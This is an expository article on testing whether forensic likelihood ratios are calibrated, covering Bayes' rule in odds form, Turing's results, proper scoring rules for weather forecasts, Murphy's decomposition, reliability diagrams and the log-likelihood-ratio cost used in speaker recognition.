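# Calibration of likelihood ratios: testing whether stated evidential strength matches actual strength

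## What it means for a likelihood ratio to be calibrated

A likelihood ratio (LR) expresses how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Forensic laboratories report LRs for DNA, glass fragments, paint, fingerprints and voices. In these comparisons, the first hypothesis (H1) is usually that two items come from the same source, and the second (H2) is that they come from different sources. An LR of 10,000 means that the findings are 10,000 times more probable if the items come from the same source than if they come from different sources.

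An LR system, which may be a computer program or a human expert, is calibrated if it returns an LR of 10,000 exactly 10,000 times as often in same-source comparisons as in different-source comparisons, and likewise for every other value it returns. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, point out that many forensic systems are exceptionally good at telling the two kinds of comparison apart but may still attach the wrong numbers to them. If the numbers are wrong, an expert who explains them to a jury in the usual words ("so many times more likely") misinforms the jury.

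### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2. Written in odds, Bayes' rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

Suppose a juror, before hearing about the glass, puts the odds that a fragment on the suspect's jacket came from the broken window at 1 to 1,000. The expert reports an LR of 10,000. If the juror uses this evidence correctly, the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. A second juror who started at 1 to 1,000,000 and also uses it correctly ends at 1 to 100, or about 1%.

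The example also shows why the expert reports only the LR and leaves the prior odds to the court. Prior odds depend on everything else in the case, which the glass examiner has not heard and has no special competence to judge. They can also change greatly depending on how one frames the question. Good remarks in *Weight of Evidence* that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is far smaller if we regard him as a random inhabitant of the world than if we know that he lives in the village where the crime took place.

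Lund and Iyer (2017), however, in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object to the idea that one person can supply an LR for another to use. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, observe that few texts explain what the recipient should do with the number. If the recipient simply multiplies their prior odds by it, it matters a good deal whether the LR matches the actual strength of the evidence.

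### From rain forecasts to likelihood ratios

Calibration is most familiar from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 90% of the days for which she gives a 0.9 probability of rain, and similarly for every other probability she uses. Checking each forecast value requires only one frequency.

An LR of 10 is not the probability of anything, so no single frequency can match it. It takes two. Hannig, Riman and colleagues, in *Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?*, put the contrast plainly: a system is calibrated if the value r occurs r times as often under the first hypothesis as under the second. In symbols,

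P(LR = v | H1) / P(LR = v | H2) = v

for every value v that the system can return. (Where the LR varies continuously, probability densities take the place of the probabilities.) The left-hand side is itself a likelihood ratio. Its evidence is no longer the glass or the voice but the bare fact that the system returned v. Hence the usual slogan, "the LR of the LR is the LR".

A correctly computed LR has this property automatically. Each possible finding whose correct LR is v is v times as probable under H1 as under H2. The total probability of these findings, which is the probability of the output v, is therefore also v times as high under H1. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) explains why the equation can still serve as a test. A system computes its LRs from a statistical model, and the equation always holds within that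 model but not necessarily outside it. If we run the system on fresh recordings of known speakers and count how often each value appears under each hypothesis, the counts may disagree with the model.

Likelihood ratios are often miscalibrated. Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics of the degree of calibration?*, says this usually happens because examiners take many measurements of each item and fit a complex model to them, with too little data to estimate its parameters reliably.

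### Why the prior drops out

The definition for LRs and the definition for probabilities are two forms of one requirement. Let θ be the prior odds, and write g(v) and f(v) for the probabilities that the system returns v under H1 and under H2. Someone who takes the output at face value arrives at posterior odds of

v × θ.

Among the cases in which the system actually returns v, the odds that H1 is true are

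(g(v) / f(v)) × θ.

The two agree exactly when g(v)/f(v) = v, which is the definition of calibration for LRs. Because θ cancels, if they agree at one prior other than 0 or 1, they agree at all priors. Hannig and Iyer prove this as a lemma, and Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) give the same derivation in logarithms in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*.

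Suppose a system returns LR = 10 in 20% of same-source comparisons and in 2% of different-source comparisons. In a test with 1,000 comparisons of each kind, the value 10 appears 200 times in the first group and 20 times in the second. The odds that a pair with this value is same-source are therefore 10 to 1, as they should be with even prior odds. If the test has only 100 same-source comparisons and still has 1,000 different-source ones, the value appears 20 times in each group and the odds are even. This is also correct, because the prior odds are now 1 to 10, and 10 times 1/10 is 1. Because the prior odds cancel in this way, a tester can use any available mixture of comparisons, and it need not resemble the prior odds in any court case.

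The argument holds whether g and f are frequencies or personal probabilities. Hannig and Iyer first treat them as a judge's or juror's own probabilities for what the expert will report. On that reading, an expert's LR can be calibrated for one recipient and not for another, and a juror with reason to think the expert reports LRs of 10,000 too readily should discount them. The frequency reading is narrower, but it is the one that can be checked using comparisons of known origin.

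### An LR of 10 that is worth 0.56

*Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps, 2021) gives an example of a badly calibrated system. This hypothetical system has processed 100 cases in which H1 is true and 100 in which H2 is true. It returned LR = 10 in 50 of the first group and in 90 of the second. The likelihood ratio for an output of 10 is therefore 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, so getting this output mildly favours H2, even though its stated value favours H1 tenfold.

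A juror who started with even prior odds and trusted a likelihood ratio of about 10 would assign H1 a probability of 91%. H1 was true in 50 (36%) of the 140 cases in which that value appeared.

The 90 cases are misleading evidence, meaning that their LRs point to the wrong hypothesis. Even a calibrated system produces some misleading evidence, at a rate implied by its LRs, but 90 cases is far too many for an LR of 10. Vergeer and colleagues distinguish four general patterns of miscalibration: the LRs may be all too large, all too small, too extreme (values above 1 are too high and values below 1 are too low), or too weak (all values are too close to 1). They also mention a fault, common in published data sets, in which a few LRs are misleading and enormous while the rest seem well calibrated.

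### The mean of one and the 1/k bound

Calibration puts tight limits on what can happen when H2 is true. Rearranged, the definition reads v × P(LR = v | H2) = P(LR = v | H1). Adding up both sides over all values of v gives the mean LR under H2 on the left and a total probability on the right:

mean of LR when H2 is true = 1.

The right-hand side adds up to 1 only if every LR value that can occur under H1 can also occur under H2. The definition guarantees this for finite values, but an infinite LR can occur only under H1. If H1 produces, with probability 0.3, findings that are impossible under H2, the finite values account for only 0.7 of the total, so the mean LR when H2 is true is 0.7. By the same reasoning with the hypotheses swapped, the mean of 1/LR when H1 is true is 1, provided that an LR of zero never occurs.

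The LR in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1, the neutral value, which may seem odd. Good's illustration is a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one third of the time, with the other five faces equally likely. A six has an LR of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 in favour of loading, and any other face has (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5. If the die is fair, the mean is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. On average, five rolls in six give weak evidence that it is fair, and one in six gives stronger evidence that it is loaded. In general, the LRs under H2 are skewed, with most below 1 and a thin tail of large ones.

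Hannig and Iyer stress that a mean of one does not establish calibration. An observer who confuses the faces of a die might report an LR of 2 for every *one* and 0.8 for every other face. On a fair die these reports still average 1, although a *one* is actually evidence against loading, with an LR of 0.8. The average is also a poor test in practice because it depends heavily on rare large values.

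The second consequence concerns those large values directly. Under H2, each value v of at least k has a probability equal to its probability under H1 divided by v, and so at most that probability divided by k. Adding these up,

P(LR ≥ k | H2) ≤ 1/k.

A calibrated system returns an LR of 10,000 or more in at most one in 10,000 different-source comparisons, whatever the evidence or model. A system that returns such a value five times in 1,000 different-source comparisons is therefore almost certainly overstating the strength of the evidence.

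### Where the ideas came from

These results predate this use of the word "calibration". Alan Turing worked most of them out in 1940 or 1941, while breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. The record comes mainly from I. J. Good, his statistical assistant there. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) reports that Turing noticed the mean of one, and that it is equivalent to an identity Abraham Wald published in 1944 in his work on sequential testing. *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, a paper by Good that the US National Security Agency released in 2011, also credits Turing with the theorem behind the slogan. Turing worked with the logarithm of the LR, which Good calls the weight of evidence. The theorem is that the weight of evidence of a weight of evidence is that same weight. Good first heard of the 1/k bound from G. C. Wall in 1949 and thought it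 was probably already in Wald's book.

The idea also comes from signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how an observer tells a signal from noise. Hannig, Riman and colleagues trace "the LR of the LR is the LR" to Green and Swets's 1966 textbook on the subject. Noé and colleagues, like Morrison, trace it to a work by Theodore Birdsall, who had been applying the theory to radar since the early 1950s.

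Turing and Good treated the equation as a theorem about LRs that they assumed were correct. Speaker-recognition researchers made it a requirement for LRs that might be incorrect.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system that returns LR = 1 for every comparison is perfectly calibrated, because it returns 1 with certainty under both hypotheses and the ratio of those two probabilities is 1. It is also useless, because it has no discrimination. Discrimination is how well a system's outputs separate cases where one hypothesis is true from cases where the other is true, regardless of the particular values it assigns.

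A system can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Multiplying every output of a good, calibrated system by 1,000 ruins its calibration but keeps the cases in the same order. Every measure of separation therefore stays the same, including the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where a system misses same-source pairs as often as it wrongly accepts different-source pairs). Dividing the outputs by 1,000 fixes the problem. Recalibration, which transforms a system's outputs so that they become better calibrated, can often correct such failures, but no relabelling of its outputs will give the always-1 system any discrimination. Proper scoring rules, which forecasters use to grade probabilities, penalise both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

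Many calibrated systems of varying quality fall between the useless one and the ideal one, and they can disagree about the same piece of evidence. In the die example, a second observer might learn only whether the roll was even or odd. The loaded die comes up even with probability 3/5 and the fair die with probability 1/2, so this observer reports an LR of 1.2 for even and 0.8 for odd. When the die shows a two, the first observer reports 0.8, which favors the fair die, and the second reports 1.2, which favors the loaded die. Both observers are calibrated and neither has made a mistake, but the second has less information.

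Real systems differ in how much of the evidence they use. Hannig and Iyer note that some DNA software uses only the positions of the peaks in the laboratory's output, while other software also uses their heights. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer point out that in voice comparison, the LR may capture all the relevant information a model can extract from a similarity score, but the score may not capture all the relevant information in the two recordings. A calibrated LR therefore accurately summarizes the strength of whatever information the system used. Whether the case also has one true LR is disputed, and calibration does not settle the question.

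Hannig and Iyer show that a juror who could study the findings directly and form a personal LR would do worse, by their own standards, to use the expert's LR instead, unless the two LRs agreed for every possible finding. Most jurors, however, cannot study findings such as an electropherogram in this way.

### The Gaussian case

One family of calibrated systems is simple enough to write down completely, and researchers use it constantly as a reference. Morrison gives a worked instance. A system compares pairs of items and produces a similarity score x. Different-source scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 3, same-source scores follow one with mean 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The natural logarithm of the LR for a score x is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

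y = ((x − 3)² − (x − 6)²) / 2 = −13.5 + 3x

A score of 4.5, halfway between the means, gives y = 0 and an LR of 1. A score of 6 gives y = 4.5 and an LR of about 90.

Because the map is a straight line, the log LRs are normal too. Their means are −13.5 + 3 × 3 = −4.5 for different-source pairs and −13.5 + 3 × 6 = +4.5 for same-source pairs, and their standard deviation is 3. If we treat y as a new score and repeat the calculation with these means and this standard deviation, the log LR of y is y itself.

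The number 4.5 is half of 3 squared, which follows a general pattern. If the log LRs of a calibrated system are normal under one hypothesis, they are normal under the other with the same variance σ², and their means are +σ²/2 under H1 and −σ²/2 under H2. This is because calibration requires the density of the log LR y under H1 to equal its density under H2 multiplied by e^y. If the H2 density is normal with mean m and variance σ², multiplying it by e^y moves the mean to m + σ², leaves the variance unchanged, and scales the curve by the constant e^(m + σ²/2). Since the total probability must remain 1, that constant must be 1, so m = −σ²/2.

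This result is also Turing's, and Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published it in 1954 in connection with radar. It leaves a Gaussian system with a single free parameter, so once we know how well the system discriminates, calibration determines everything else about its LRs. For σ = 3 the equal error rate is 6.7%, so even a calibrated system gives about one different-source pair in 15 an LR above 1. An LR of 100 or more occurs in roughly 0.12% of different-source comparisons, well below the 1% that the 1/k bound allows. The mean LR across all different-source comparisons is 1, as calibration requires, but half of that mean comes from the 0.13% of them with LRs above 90.

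The spread surprised Good, who called it disturbing in the application to radar. In his example, a system's average log LR for a true hypothesis corresponds to an LR of 40. The LR has a one-in-six chance of being above about 630, a one-in-six chance of being below 2.5, and about a 1-in-740 chance of favoring the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer tested how well a speaker-recognition system fits this Gaussian model, using 25 combinations of recording lengths. If same-source and different-source scores were normal with equal variances, a plot of one error rate against the other would be a straight line with slope −1 on suitably scaled axes. The average slope was −0.99. They still do not recommend the Gaussian assumption as a general method of recalibration, because many systems' scores do not fit it. Calibration does not require it either, since certain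 pairs of gamma distributions satisfy the definition, as do mixtures of calibrated Gaussians. Logistic regression, the usual tool for recalibration, can leave LRs far from perfectly calibrated. Morrison's *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* instead proposes warping a system's scores towards a perfectly calibrated pair of normal distributions.

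## Weather forecasts: how scoring rules separate calibration from discrimination

Meteorologists had argued for more than fifty years about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to grade those stated as probabilities. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system". Working out which forecast would earn a good mark was often easier than analysing the weather, so a forecaster might write down something other than what she expected. Brier wanted a grading method that gave her no reason to do this.

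The Brier score, in its modern form, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as modern ones, which run from 0 to 1. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three days, the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Someone who knew only that it rains on 30% of days and forecast 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21.

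Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with the actual weather. It rained in 7% of the cases where the forecast probability was below 0.2, but in only half of those where it was 0.8 or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust her scale. Brier added that a good match between forecasts and frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were. The most useful forecasts are those near 0 or 1, so one also has to know how often the forecaster makes them.

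### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule penalizes stated probabilities so that a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when they state their actual probability. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose the forecaster's actual probability of rain is p and she states x. Her expected penalty is

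p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on what she states, and the first is zero only if x = p.

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome looks just as reasonable, but it is not proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x,

which is a straight line in x. If p is above one half the line slopes downwards, and the forecaster does best to state 1. With an actual probability of 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.42 if she is honest and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

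The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, credit it to a 1952 paper by Good. The slope of its expected value is (x − p)/(x(1 − x)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at x = p.

The two rules differ most on confident errors. These are the penalties if it does not rain, with natural logarithms:

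| Stated probability of rain | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast of 0.9999 only slightly more than a wrong forecast of 0.99, while the logarithmic score penalizes it twice as much. This matters for LRs because they can span many orders of magnitude. At even prior odds, the two forecasts correspond roughly to misleading LRs of 10,000 and 100, which the Brier score hardly distinguishes.

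Ferrer and Ramos explain proper scores as the costs of decisions. Suppose that protecting a crop costs c, and that rain on an unprotected crop costs 1. A farmer who trusts the forecast protects the crop whenever the stated probability of rain exceeds c. Her cost is itself a proper score, but not a strictly proper one, because the forecast affects it only through being above or below c. Averaged over farmers whose values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the extra cost compared with perfect foresight is exactly half the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score comes from the same average with much more weight on values of c near 0 and 1, that is, on farmers who protect the crop even when rain is very unlikely and those who protect it only when rain is almost certain.

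### Splitting the score

A single score mixes calibration with discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group the days by the probability stated, and compare the frequency of rain in each group with that probability and with the base rate, the frequency of rain over all the days. Then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term, which meteorologists call reliability, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event occurred in that forecast's group. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between the group frequencies and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the weather.

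Take a forecaster who says 0.9 on 50 days, of which 40 are rainy, and 0.2 on another 50 days, of which 10 are rainy. Her Brier score is

(40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.165.

The frequencies in the two groups are 0.8 and 0.2, and the base rate is 0.5. The calibration term is half of (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.005, since the forecasts of 0.2 are exactly right. Resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So

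0.165 = 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) obtains the same terms more simply, as differences between scores. If we recalibrate the forecaster by replacing each 0.9 with 0.8, her score falls by 0.005 to 0.16, and that improvement is the calibration term. Someone who said 0.5 every day would score 0.25, which is 0.09 higher than the recalibrated score, and that difference is the resolution.

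Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that proper scores in general can be split this way. For the forecaster above, the logarithmic score is 0.523 = 0.022 − 0.193 + 0.693. Her overconfidence cancels about 12% of what she gains from discrimination, compared with about 6% under the Brier score.

Recalibration can improve the calibration term but not resolution, as Zhu and Ebert note. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that under any strictly proper rule, someone who recalibrates a miscalibrated forecaster's statements, and knows nothing else about the weather, gets a better score than the forecaster does. (This assumes that the true frequencies are known and that the forecaster may state any probability.)

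Poor calibration can worsen a forecast's score by more than discrimination improves it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, scored forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, for 92 days in the summer of 2016. The European weather centre's ensemble, a set of 52 simulations, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for stating the base rate every day. Its discrimination improved the score by 0.044, but its miscalibration worsened it by 0.066. A purely statistical forecast had better discrimination and calibration, and scored 0.206.

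### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of the event against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below it when the stated probabilities are too high and above it when they are too low. The forecaster in the worked example has one point on the diagonal, at 0.2, and one below it, where she says 0.9 and it rains 80% of the time. The calibration term is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, and resolution is their average squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by its number of forecasts.

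*Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) uses such diagrams to compare two ways of turning hourly rain forecasts for the United States into six-hour ones. The simpler method treats the hours as independent. Wet hours cluster, so this method overstates the chance of rain at some point in the period. For example, if each hour has a 30% chance of rain, independence implies an 88% chance of rain in at least one of the six. If the hours were always all wet or all dry, the chance would be 30%. The second method is a small neural network that learns how the hours depend on each other.

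On 228 test days in 2025, when the network gave a 90% chance of more than 0.25 mm of rain 12 hours ahead, that much fell about 90% of the time. When the simpler method gave the same chance, that much fell about 77% of the time. At 48 hours, the figures were about 90% for the network and 71% for the simpler method. The two methods discriminated almost equally well because they used the same hourly forecasts, so the network's better Brier score came mainly from calibration. This suggests that recalibrating the simpler forecasts would have closed much of the gap. Hamill did not try this, arguing that recalibration would lower the highest probabilities and could not use information about how the hours relate to one another.

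The diagram is harder to read when there are few forecasts per point. Suppose it rains on 8 of 10 days for which the forecast was 0.9. If the days are independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 8 or fewer rainy days 26% of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence of miscalibration. The same gap over 50 days, as in the worked example, is stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see 40 or fewer rainy days only about 2.5% of the time. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding "consistency bars" to the diagram to show how far each point might stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. Confidence bands surround the observed curve instead, and show which true frequencies are compatible with the data.

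Even millions of forecasts may include few at the extremes. At 48 hours, Hamill's network forecast a 100% chance of more than 10 mm of rain at only 276 points, compared with about 2 million points for a 30% chance. More than 10 mm fell at all 276. Hamill estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole test days, because neighbouring points often lie under the same storm and are not independent. In every resample containing these points, the observed frequency was also 100%, so the uncertainty band had zero width.

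If forecasts take many values, the analyst must also decide how to group them into bins. For one of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues got very different diagrams using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. They recommend choosing the bins from the data with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which fits a non-decreasing curve.

Small groups also inflate the calibration term, because chance gaps between forecast and observed frequency count as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, ten times each, has an expected calibration term of about 0.017, more than three times that of the overconfident forecaster above. If every forecast has a different value, each group contains one day, so its frequency is 0 or 1 and the recalibrated score is a perfect zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a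 later paper by Bröcker, shows that the split computed on a finite sample overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts have zero resolution because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The equivalent in likelihood ratios is a system that always returns 1.

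A forecaster may not even need to know the base rate to be well calibrated. Foster and Hart (2022) observe that forecasters can always make their calibration error arbitrarily small, and conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score instead.

DeGroot and Fienberg asked when one calibrated forecaster is better than another. They call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could imitate B's forecasts by passing A's through a randomising device, without looking at the weather. A forecaster who always gives the same probability is the least refined, and one who always says 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined.

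Many pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked this way. Suppose A gives a 0.8 chance of rain on 50 days and 0.2 on another 50, and is calibrated. B is certain and correct on 32 days and gives a 0.5 chance on the other 68, and it rains on half the days in each group. Neither set of forecasts can be derived from the other. A has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.170), but B has the better logarithmic score (0.471 against 0.500). Every strictly proper rule ranks the more refined of two calibrated forecasters higher, but when neither is more refined, the ranking can depend on the rule.

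Averaging calibrated forecasters does not necessarily preserve calibration. With a base rate of 0.3, averaging the perfect forecaster with the constant one gives 0.65 on every rainy day and 0.15 on every dry day, so it always rains when the average is 0.65. Averaging can still be worthwhile. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) combined an AI ensemble with the UK Met Office's physics-based one to forecast British temperatures. The blend had higher resolution than the better of the two at every lead time and threshold they examined, and was about as well calibrated. In a separate experiment, they recalibrated two ensembles before blending them, and recalibrating the blend improved it further.

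### Dawid's well-calibrated Bayesian

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what forecasters should think about their own calibration. His forecaster is coherent, meaning her probabilities obey the laws of probability and so do not commit her to a set of bets that is bound to lose. Each day she states her probability of rain tomorrow given everything she has learned, including how her earlier forecasts turned out.

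Test days can be chosen by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows before each day's weather. Dawid proved that, if the set of chosen days grows without limit, she must be certain that the difference between the frequency of rain on those days and her average forecast for them will shrink to zero. According to her own probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero given the past, so the errors average out. For example, if the chosen days are those on which she says about 0.3, she must be certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run.

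Dawid found this result troubling, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and any sensible one accepts that she might be. Suppose she gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the temperature exceeds it on 80% of a long run of days. Her latest median already takes that record into account, so it would be incoherent for her to raise it to correct for the record. Dawid preferred to give up coherence here and treat one's own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system that one would replace if it failed.

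In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent but will soon be wrong. Kadane also doubted that anyone could state in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, as the theorem assumes, and he pointed out that no finite record can contradict the theorem because it concerns an infinite sequence. His reply makes the theorem less paradoxical, but it also confirms that coherence does not guarantee calibration, which has to be checked against outcomes.

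The theorem lets us choose which days to test, which also suggests a better test of the forecaster who knows nothing and always states the base rate. She passes when we test all days together, but if rain tends to follow rain, she fails when we test only the days after a rainy one.

### Scores depend on the base rate

DeGroot and Fienberg also describe a forecaster by how often she gives each forecast on rainy days and on dry days. The ratio of these two frequencies is the LR of her forecast. In the worked example, she says 0.9 on 40 of the 50 rainy days and 10 of the 50 dry days, so the LR is 4. A forecast of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so with even prior odds she is in effect claiming an LR of 9.

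The scores in this section evaluate the posterior probability rather than that LR itself, and they are averaged over test cases in which the event has a particular base rate. This suits a weather forecaster, who works in one climate and has already included its base rate in her forecasts. But a forensic LR must be usable by people with very different prior odds.

Suppose a system reports an LR of 10,000 when the correct value is 100. In a test with equal numbers of same-source and different-source comparisons, the stated posterior probability is 0.9999 and the correct one is 0.990, so each occurrence of this LR adds only about 0.0001 to the calibration part of the Brier score. For a juror with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the stated posterior probability is 0.91 and the correct one is 0.09, and the same error adds 0.67. In the balanced test, the error is easier to see with the logarithmic score,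 where it adds 0.04, but this still rises to 1.9 at the juror's prior odds.

The definition of calibration for LRs does not depend on the prior, but the measured penalty for miscalibration does. A tester therefore has to choose a prior for scoring LRs or repeat the scoring over a range of priors. The log-likelihood-ratio cost takes the first approach and weights both hypotheses equally.

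## Speaker recognition: the log-likelihood-ratio cost

A speaker-recognition system compares recordings and estimates how strongly they suggest that the same person is speaking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested such systems in open evaluations since 1996, and more than 75 research sites have taken part, according to NIST's *SRE12 Results*. NIST sends the sites a large set of comparisons, the sites return their systems' outputs, and NIST scores these against the known answers. In 2012, most of the test recordings were excerpts from telephone conversations, each containing 20 to 160 seconds of speech, and NIST paired only speakers of the same sex.

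The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), the most widely used single measure of LR quality, came from speaker recognition research. Researchers needed it because the original scoring method evaluated each system at only one threshold.

### From yes/no decisions to likelihood ratios

Until 2010, a system had to give a yes/no decision for each comparison, along with a score. NIST's main measure was the detection cost,

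π × C_miss × P_miss + (1 − π) × C_fa × P_fa.

P_miss is the share of same-source comparisons that the system rejects, and P_fa is the share of different-source comparisons that it accepts (false alarms). The other three numbers, which NIST fixed in advance, are the prior probability π that the speaker is the same and the costs of the two kinds of error.

The prior probability that the speakers match and the costs of a miss and a false alarm determine the best threshold for a correct LR. Making a miss more costly changes the best decision in the same way as raising the prior, so *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) combines all three numbers into one "effective prior" with equal costs. From 1997 to 2008, NIST's effective prior was about 0.092, which means accepting a match whenever the LR is above about 9.9. In 2010 NIST lowered it to 0.001, which raised the threshold to 999.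 Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants did not at first know how to recalibrate their systems, and that NIST had underestimated how many comparisons it would need.

Checking decisions at a single known threshold is a weak test of calibration. Suppose a system's scores give the lowest detection cost with a cut-off of 3. Its developer can add a constant to every score to move that cut-off to NIST's threshold. The system then makes the best decisions it can at that threshold, but outputs far from it may still greatly overstate or understate the evidence. Someone with different prior odds or costs would need another threshold, and would discover any miscalibration there only after relying on the outputs. Brümmer (2012), in *The role of proper scoring rules*, argues more generally that yes/no decisions depend on fixed priors and costs, and so suit only a narrow range of uses.

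For its 2006 evaluation, NIST invited participants to submit LRs that did not depend on its chosen prior and costs. In 2012 it required the natural logarithm of the LR for every comparison and stopped asking for decisions. The evaluation plan, NIST (2012), explains that the field had generally accepted log LRs as scores, and that NIST could now apply the threshold itself. The main measure was still a detection cost, but NIST averaged it over two thresholds, 99 and 999, partly to make calibration matter over a wider range. It also computed Cllr as an alternative. The 2018 plan, NIST (2018), still required log LRs.

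### The formula

In *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed a measure for systems that report LRs and leave the decision to the user. The measure applies the logarithmic score, one of the proper scoring rules used for weather forecasts, at even prior odds.

With even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the LR, so the posterior probability of H1 is LR/(1 + LR) and that of H2 is 1/(1 + LR). The logarithmic penalty, taken to base 2, is therefore log₂(1 + 1/LR) if H1 is true and log₂(1 + LR) if H2 is true. Cllr averages the penalties within each kind of comparison, and then averages the two results:

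Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source comparisons + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source comparisons]

Averaging the penalties for same-source and different-source comparisons separately keeps the prior odds even, whatever the mix of comparisons in the test. If a system always returns LR = 1, every penalty is log₂ 2 = 1, so Cllr is 1. A perfect system, which returns infinity for every same-source comparison and zero for every different-source one, has a Cllr of 0. Cllr has no upper limit, and a single LR of zero for a same-source comparison makes it infinite.

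Here is a complete example with six comparisons:

| Comparison | LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source | 8 | log₂(1 + 1/8) = 0.170 |
| Same-source | 2 | log₂(1 + 1/2) = 0.585 |
| Same-source | 1/2 | log₂(1 + 2) = 1.585 |
| Different-source | 2 | log₂(1 + 2) = 1.585 |
| Different-source | 1/4 | log₂(1 + 1/4) = 0.322 |
| Different-source | 1/8 | log₂(1 + 1/8) = 0.170 |

The mean penalty is 0.780 for the same-source comparisons and 0.692 for the different-source ones, so Cllr is 0.736. The two misleading LRs account for 72% of the total penalty, although both are mild. A misleading LR of 100 would incur a penalty of 6.66, and each further doubling of the LR would add about 1.

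Brümmer and du Preez describe the measure as the effective amount of information that the system delivers to its user. At even prior odds, the user starts with one bit of uncertainty. Ramos-Castro, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Ortega-Garcia (2006) explain in *Likelihood Ratio Calibration in a Transparent and Testable Forensic Speaker Recognition Framework* that 1 − Cllr is the part of that uncertainty the system removes, which is 0.264 bits in the example. If Cllr is above 1, a user with even prior odds is worse off, on average, believing the LRs than ignoring them.

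### An average over many decisions

Brümmer and du Preez also interpret Cllr as a total error rate over a range of uses. This addresses the concern that prior odds of 1 to 1 seem arbitrary, since hardly any user will have exactly those odds.

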